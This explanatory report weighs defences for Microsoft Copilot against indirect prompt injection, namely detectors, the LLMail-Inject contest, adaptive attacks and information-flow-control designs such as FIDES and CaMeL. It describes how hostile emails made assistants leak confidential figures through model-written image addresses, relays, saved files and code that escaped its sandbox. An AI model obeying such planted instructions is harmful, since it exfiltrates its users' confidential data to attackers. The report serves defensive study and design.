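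Reddy and Gujral recommend a "hard separation" between trusted and untrusted content, which they write could have blocked EchoLeak. Their example puts tags around outside text and tells the model to treat it as non-authoritative. This separation is weaker than they suggest, because the model may still follow instructions in a tagged email.

Microsoft also offers a classifier, Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages. It announced the public preview in March 2024 (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*), well before Aim Labs had a working attack. Microsoft has not said whether Copilot's own classifier was Prompt Shields.

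Other detectors use more than the wording of the email. TaskTracker, a Microsoft research project, compares the model's internal activity before and after it processes outside text for signs that it has taken on a new task. Developers can also ask another language model, called an LLM judge, whether an email contains an injection.

### A contest on a simulated mail assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to defeat these defences. The simulated assistant could search a mailbox and send email. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to write an email that would take control of the assistant. The organisers told them how each defence worked and gave them feedback on every attempt.

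The hardest scenario closely resembled EchoLeak. A simulated user asked about the second-quarter budget, and the search returned the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email had to be among them, escape detection and make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email. The main difference was that this assistant had a tool for sending email, while Copilot could leak data only through its answer.

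Some of the successful emails read like ordinary office mail, as Aim Labs' did. In one, a friendly colleague asks about a forgotten confirmation, complains about an angry boss and offers pizza and beer as thanks.

In the contest's main phase, fewer than 1 per cent of about 371,000 submissions succeeded from start to finish. The defences stopped about 88 per cent of the emails that would otherwise have worked, catching roughly 21,400 and missing about 3,000. Disguising the attacks also made them less effective. The assistant tried to send mail in response to 19 per cent of the emails that the defences caught, but only 4 per cent of those they missed.

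The success rate per email makes the defences look stronger than they were, because participants could keep trying. The next table shows how many teams eventually stole the forecast from an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It also gives the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success in that scenario, though this number varied very widely between teams.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success |
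|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 55 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 165 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 535 |
| All of them together | 17% | Not reported |

The text classifier, a Microsoft production model, did worst. When the organisers later ran it on about 25,000 emails that had made the assistant send mail, it detected 60 per cent of them, while the judge detected 99 per cent. The judge took much more compute because it requires another call to a language model.

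Combining defences helped, but one team in six still got past all of them. In a second phase, the organisers strengthened every defence, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. That result is encouraging but narrower, because no scenario in that phase required the attacker to steal data.

Newer models resisted more attacks but were still vulnerable. The organisers replayed attacks from the contest on models that participants had never targeted, and 58 per cent worked on GPT-4o and 23 per cent on GPT-5. They worked 32 per cent of the time on Meta SecAlign, which its developers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection and which had failed less than 5 per cent of the time in earlier tests. In a 2026 revision of the paper, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attack emails using techniques from the contest. Without any refinement, ten worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

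Contest participants could not see the assistant's replies. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025) quotes a grand prize winner who pointed out that a real attacker would first test on their own account. The hidden replies made the contest harder than a real attack, but the organisers also made it easier by giving participants explanations of the defences that a real attacker would not get.

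### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. Testing it against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and revises the attack until it works, is fairer for a product that foreign intelligence services may target.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, tested eight defences this way and got past all of them, with success rates above 50 per cent. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported a larger test. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that would benefit from a working defence. According to DZone, they broke all twelve published defences they tried, most with success rates above 90 per cent.

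A very good detector can still leave a patient attacker with good odds. In the contest, the best combination of detectors recognised 99.8 per cent of the working attacks. Suppose an attacker sends 500 different emails that would each work on an undefended assistant, and each has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of escaping detection. The chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. An attacker who learned from each failure and adapted the next email would have better odds.

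Filters are still useful. They need no changes to the rest of the product, they leave links and pictures in the answer, and without them a crude email might work at the first attempt. They also block some genuine mail. The contest organisers tuned their classifiers to keep false alarms below 5 per cent, and at that rate an officer who receives 200 outside messages a week could lose up to ten from her summaries. But no filter or training method guarantees protection, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) makes this point about training-based defences. A better classifier might have stopped the EchoLeak email, but Aim Labs might then have written one that got past it.

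### Labels that follow the data

Information flow control assumes that the model will sometimes follow instructions from an untrusted source. Ordinary software around the model labels each piece of data by who may have influenced it and who may read it, then blocks certain actions based on those labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

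When the model receives two texts together, everyone who influenced either text may have influenced the result. Only people who may read both texts may read it. Suppose a hostile email from the contractor and a confidential budget memo enter the officer's context together:

| | Who may have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's question | Officer | Anyone |
| The contractor's email | Contractor | Contractor and officer |
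| The budget memo | Director | Officer and director |
| Copilot's answer | Officer, contractor and director | Officer |

FIDES gives the model's answer the combined labels of everything in the context, even if the model used only the memo, because nobody can reliably trace which passages shaped an answer. Instructions in the email cannot change its label, since the model does not assign the labels.

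FIDES can then apply two rules. An integrity rule permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted source influenced it. A confidentiality rule permits data to go only to people listed as readers on its label. In an EchoLeak-type attack, the answer contains an image address that ends with a figure from the memo. If the browser requested the image, it would break the confidentiality rule by sending the figure to the contractor, who is not allowed to read the memo. The request would also break the integrity rule, because the contractor influenced the address.

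The confidentiality and integrity rules would have given different results for the relay in Teams. If Microsoft's engineers had listed Teams as an internal service, the confidentiality rule would have allowed the request for the same reason that the Content Security Policy did. The integrity rule would still have blocked it, because that rule depends on who influenced the request, not where it goes. To stop relays, a designer should therefore block every automatic request that untrusted text may have influenced, including requests to the company's own servers.

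However, FIDES as designed would not have stopped EchoLeak. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check the rules only before the assistant uses a tool. EchoLeak used only an image in an answer, not a tool. The paper mentions that developers can check answers too. Copilot's developers would have to do this and treat displaying an image as sending data.

### Keeping outside text away from the planner

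With labels alone, one outside email would severely restrict what the assistant could do for the rest of the conversation. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding the email from the model that plans the work, which sees only a placeholder. If the task needs the email's contents, the planner passes the placeholder to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's reply is stored in another placeholder, which keeps the untrusted label.

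The planner may need information from the email to choose the next step. FIDES lets it query the email for a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether the email requests a meeting. A yes or no carries one bit of information, which leaves very little room for hostile instructions.

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses a similar division. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planning model turns the user's request into a short program before any outside text arrives. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts values from emails and documents. A hostile email cannot add a step to the program, but it can change a value, so the interpreter also records each value's sources and permitted readers.

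Suppose the officer asks such an assistant to find the agreed delivery date and send it to the contractor. The contractor's email makes the quarantined model return the agency's maximum price instead. The program is unchanged and would send whatever value it has. But the value came partly from the budget memo, which the contractor isn't allowed to read, so the interpreter blocks the message.

Hiding the email from the planner would not by itself have stopped EchoLeak. Some model has to read the officer's mail to summarize it, and a quarantined model that receives the hostile email and the memo together can write an image address just as Copilot did. The surrounding software must still check the summary before the browser displays it.

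### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks in which researchers can plant injections. Costa and colleagues used it to compare FIDES with an ordinary assistant, both running GPT-4o. In their tests, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its rules off, and none against FIDES with its rules on. Of the alternatives they tried that don't rely on detecting injections, the best withholds tools that a task does not need, and it let through about as many injections as FIDES with its rules off.

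The count of zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring recorded as successes against FIDES. The FIDES team reviewed these by hand and rejected them, for reasons such as the rules having blocked the attempted action. The team also labelled as untrusted every field in which AgentDojo plants an attack, so the labels were certain to be correct. The test shows that the rules work under that condition, but a real mailbox contains messages whose origin is unclear.

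The rules also stopped some legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks that each assistant completed with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, when nobody was attacking it:

| | Mail, calendar and files | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no rules | 70% | 82% | 96% | 88% |
| Ordinary assistant with rules | 48% | 75% | 38% | 17% |
| FIDES with rules | 65% | 68% | 56% | 54% |

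On mail, calendar and file tasks, the nearest to the budget officer's, FIDES completed 65 per cent instead of 70. Costa and colleagues call the loss "modest", which is fair for these tasks, but average completion across the four settings fell from 84 per cent to 61. Many banking tasks asked the assistant to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. Both models date from 2024, and the gain from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that newer ones would lose less, though they still could not complete tasks that the rules are meant to block.

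Research in 2026 found the same conflict and some gaps in existing defences. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an assistant with a formally verified interpreter, one mathematically proven to track information as intended. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, some kinds of task required softer rules, which the system forces the developer to state openly. The paper also reports holes in CaMeL's defences. *PACE* (2026) notes that in some products the planner also sees descriptions of tools or files that an attacker may have written. The attacker could then influence the plan even if the assistant makes it before opening any email.

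### What users would lose

A summary of the week's mail on the budget will nearly always combine contractors' messages with internal ones. Under a strict rule, the summary could contain no images that load automatically and no live links whose addresses the model had written. The officer would keep all of the text but lose the link to a contractor's quotation, and perhaps the link to her own agency's budget file. For an assistant that only answers questions, this seems a minor loss in exchange for closing the route that EchoLeak used.

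Designers could restore some of the links safely. The surrounding software could add a link to each retrieved document from its own records, so that the model never writes the address. It could also copy a link whole from the contractor's email, which leaves no room to add a figure from the memo. Copying links could still leak a little information. If the email contained 1,000 numbered links, hostile instructions could make the model display number 840 when the budget was $8.40 million, and the contractor would learn the figure if the officer clicked. Choosing among 1,000 links conveys about ten bits, far less than EchoLeak could send, and the attack would again need a click.

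Another option is for Copilot to process outside and internal text separately. David C likes a principle from an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Copilot would then summarise the contractor's email without the memo in the context, because the contractor isn't allowed to read the memo. The hostile instructions would still run, but there would be nothing in the context to steal. Copilot would summarise internal mail separately, and ordinary software would put the two summaries on the page. The officer could no longer ask Copilot how the quotation compares with the plan, which may be the question she cares about most.

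The integrity rule interferes with more work once the assistant can act. If Copilot can send mail or update records, the rule would stop it from doing so whenever an outside message had influenced the decision, and much office work consists of acting on outside messages. A designer can instead have the assistant ask the user to approve the action. RTBAS, another system that tracks labels, does this when its automatic checks cannot settle the matter. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and start approving them without thinking.

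### Saved files and running code

A rule that applied only to the chat page would have missed ReLeak's file and code attacks. To stop the file attack, Copilot would have to store the answer's labels with the document, and every service that later opened it would have to check them before requesting a link. Data could leak if even one service skipped this check, and the preview service, the search index and the malware scanner may all belong to different teams at Microsoft.

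*CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a general weakness in software that tracks where data came from. Such software does not by itself control every way data can leave the system, and one component may discard the label showing the data's origin before another can check it. When Copilot saves the file, a simpler design would remove every external address the model had written, so later services would have nothing to request.

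The rules that Costa and colleagues chose for their tests would not have been enough to stop EchoLeak. Those rules let the assistant create a file if the decision to do so came from a trusted source, but they did not check the file's contents. They would have blocked a file that the officer had not requested and that the hostile email had prompted. But if the officer had asked Copilot to save a report, they would have allowed a report containing a hostile link.

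A program needs a limit outside its own code. If Copilot writes code after processing the contractor's email and the memo, the software can give the whole sandbox the combined labels of everything that went into it and block all outside connections. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* goes further and uses a compiler to check, before the code runs, that secret data cannot reach a forbidden exit. It describes a sandbox as a useful addition in case the code escapes those checks. Both ChatMate and ReLeak defeated Copilot's existing sandbox, so a label rule enforced only within the sandbox could have failed too. A separate network control on machines that the program could not alter would be harder to get around.

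*PACE* proposes a way to look for missing checks. It maps the routes along which data can travel through a system, finds a set of points that together block every route to a forbidden action, and requires an actual check at each point. For Copilot, the map would have to include Bing, Teams and the services that process stored files. The method can miss routes that aren't on the map, and ReLeak's file attack used one that a designer could easily have left off.

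The following table applies each design to the known zero-click attacks. All entries except those for detection are inferences from how the attacks worked, because nobody has published a test of these designs on Copilot.

| Design change | EchoLeak | ReLeak through Bing | ReLeak through a file | ReLeak through code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detection of injections | Less likely to succeed | Less likely to succeed | Less likely to succeed | Less likely to succeed |
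| No automatic images at addresses the model wrote | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Integrity rule on the chat page only | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Integrity rule at every exit | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped if the network control holds |

The easiest way to stop EchoLeak would therefore have been a modest change that kept Copilot's page from loading images from addresses the model had written. Microsoft could have done this without tracking any labels. Labels become worthwhile when a product has many ways to send data out and users want to keep some of them.

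### Why some risk would remain

David C doubts that developers can do more than reduce the risk of prompt injection, so he prioritises safeguards that do not depend on a model and advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it. He is also wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not suit a language model.

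Information flow control fits this advice but leaves some risk. FIDES guarantees only that data does not flow out directly. An attacker who can see which tools the assistant uses might still learn something from its choices. Microsoft's list of threats includes leaking a single bit by making an assistant either use a tool or not.

The rules also do not ensure that Copilot's answers are true. A hostile email could still lead Copilot to tell the officer that a contractor's price is the lowest, since that changes only the text on her screen. Costa and colleagues' design does not cover such attacks, though its untrusted label would let the page warn her that outside text had influenced the answer. The same applies to Måløy's attack on Word, which halved figures and sent nothing out. A label that stayed with the text would have marked the altered report as partly the contractor's work. But if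 labels last and spread between documents, most of an agency's documents may be labelled untrusted after a few months of drafting with Copilot, and staff would learn to ignore the warning.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might restore a document's trusted label after a classifier has checked it. This would limit the spread of untrusted labels, but whether the strict rules applied would then depend on the classifier's result, so an attacker who could fool the classifier would also avoid the rules.

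### What Microsoft has put into Copilot

In July 2025, Microsoft said it used spotlighting and Prompt Shields internally. It also described three measures in Copilot that do not depend on detecting an injection. Customers could restrict Copilot's access to data with labels and DLP rules. Copilot in Outlook could draft a message, but the user had to send it. Microsoft had also blocked data theft through Markdown images after a report from Rehberger, and had taken similar steps against some untrusted links.

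Microsoft says that image block is deterministic and that the company looks for variants of each reported flaw. EchoLeak used one such variant, a reference-style Markdown image. A deterministic block is guaranteed to stop only the cases its designers wrote into it, so agencies should not take the word "deterministic" alone as reassurance.

The same Microsoft account lists FIDES and TaskTracker under research, and no published source shows that either now runs in Copilot. In another post, about web buttons that can manipulate an assistant, Microsoft says it "continues to deploy mitigations" in Copilot but does not describe their design.

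ReLeak's image request through Bing worked in the summer of 2026, so Copilot's page did not block all automatic requests that an outside email might have influenced at that time. Microsoft's repairs that autumn may have added a general block on such requests or only closed one function in Bing.

NIST's catalogue of security controls includes AC-4, "information flow enforcement", which Reddy and Gujral match to EchoLeak's link, image and relay. A federal reviewer could ask Microsoft how Copilot meets AC-4 when outside mail and internal files are in one context. The external-sender tags in Microsoft's July 2026 advisory on Outlook suggest that Copilot already uses a message's origin, but the advisory does not say whether a tag affects what Copilot may do with its answer.
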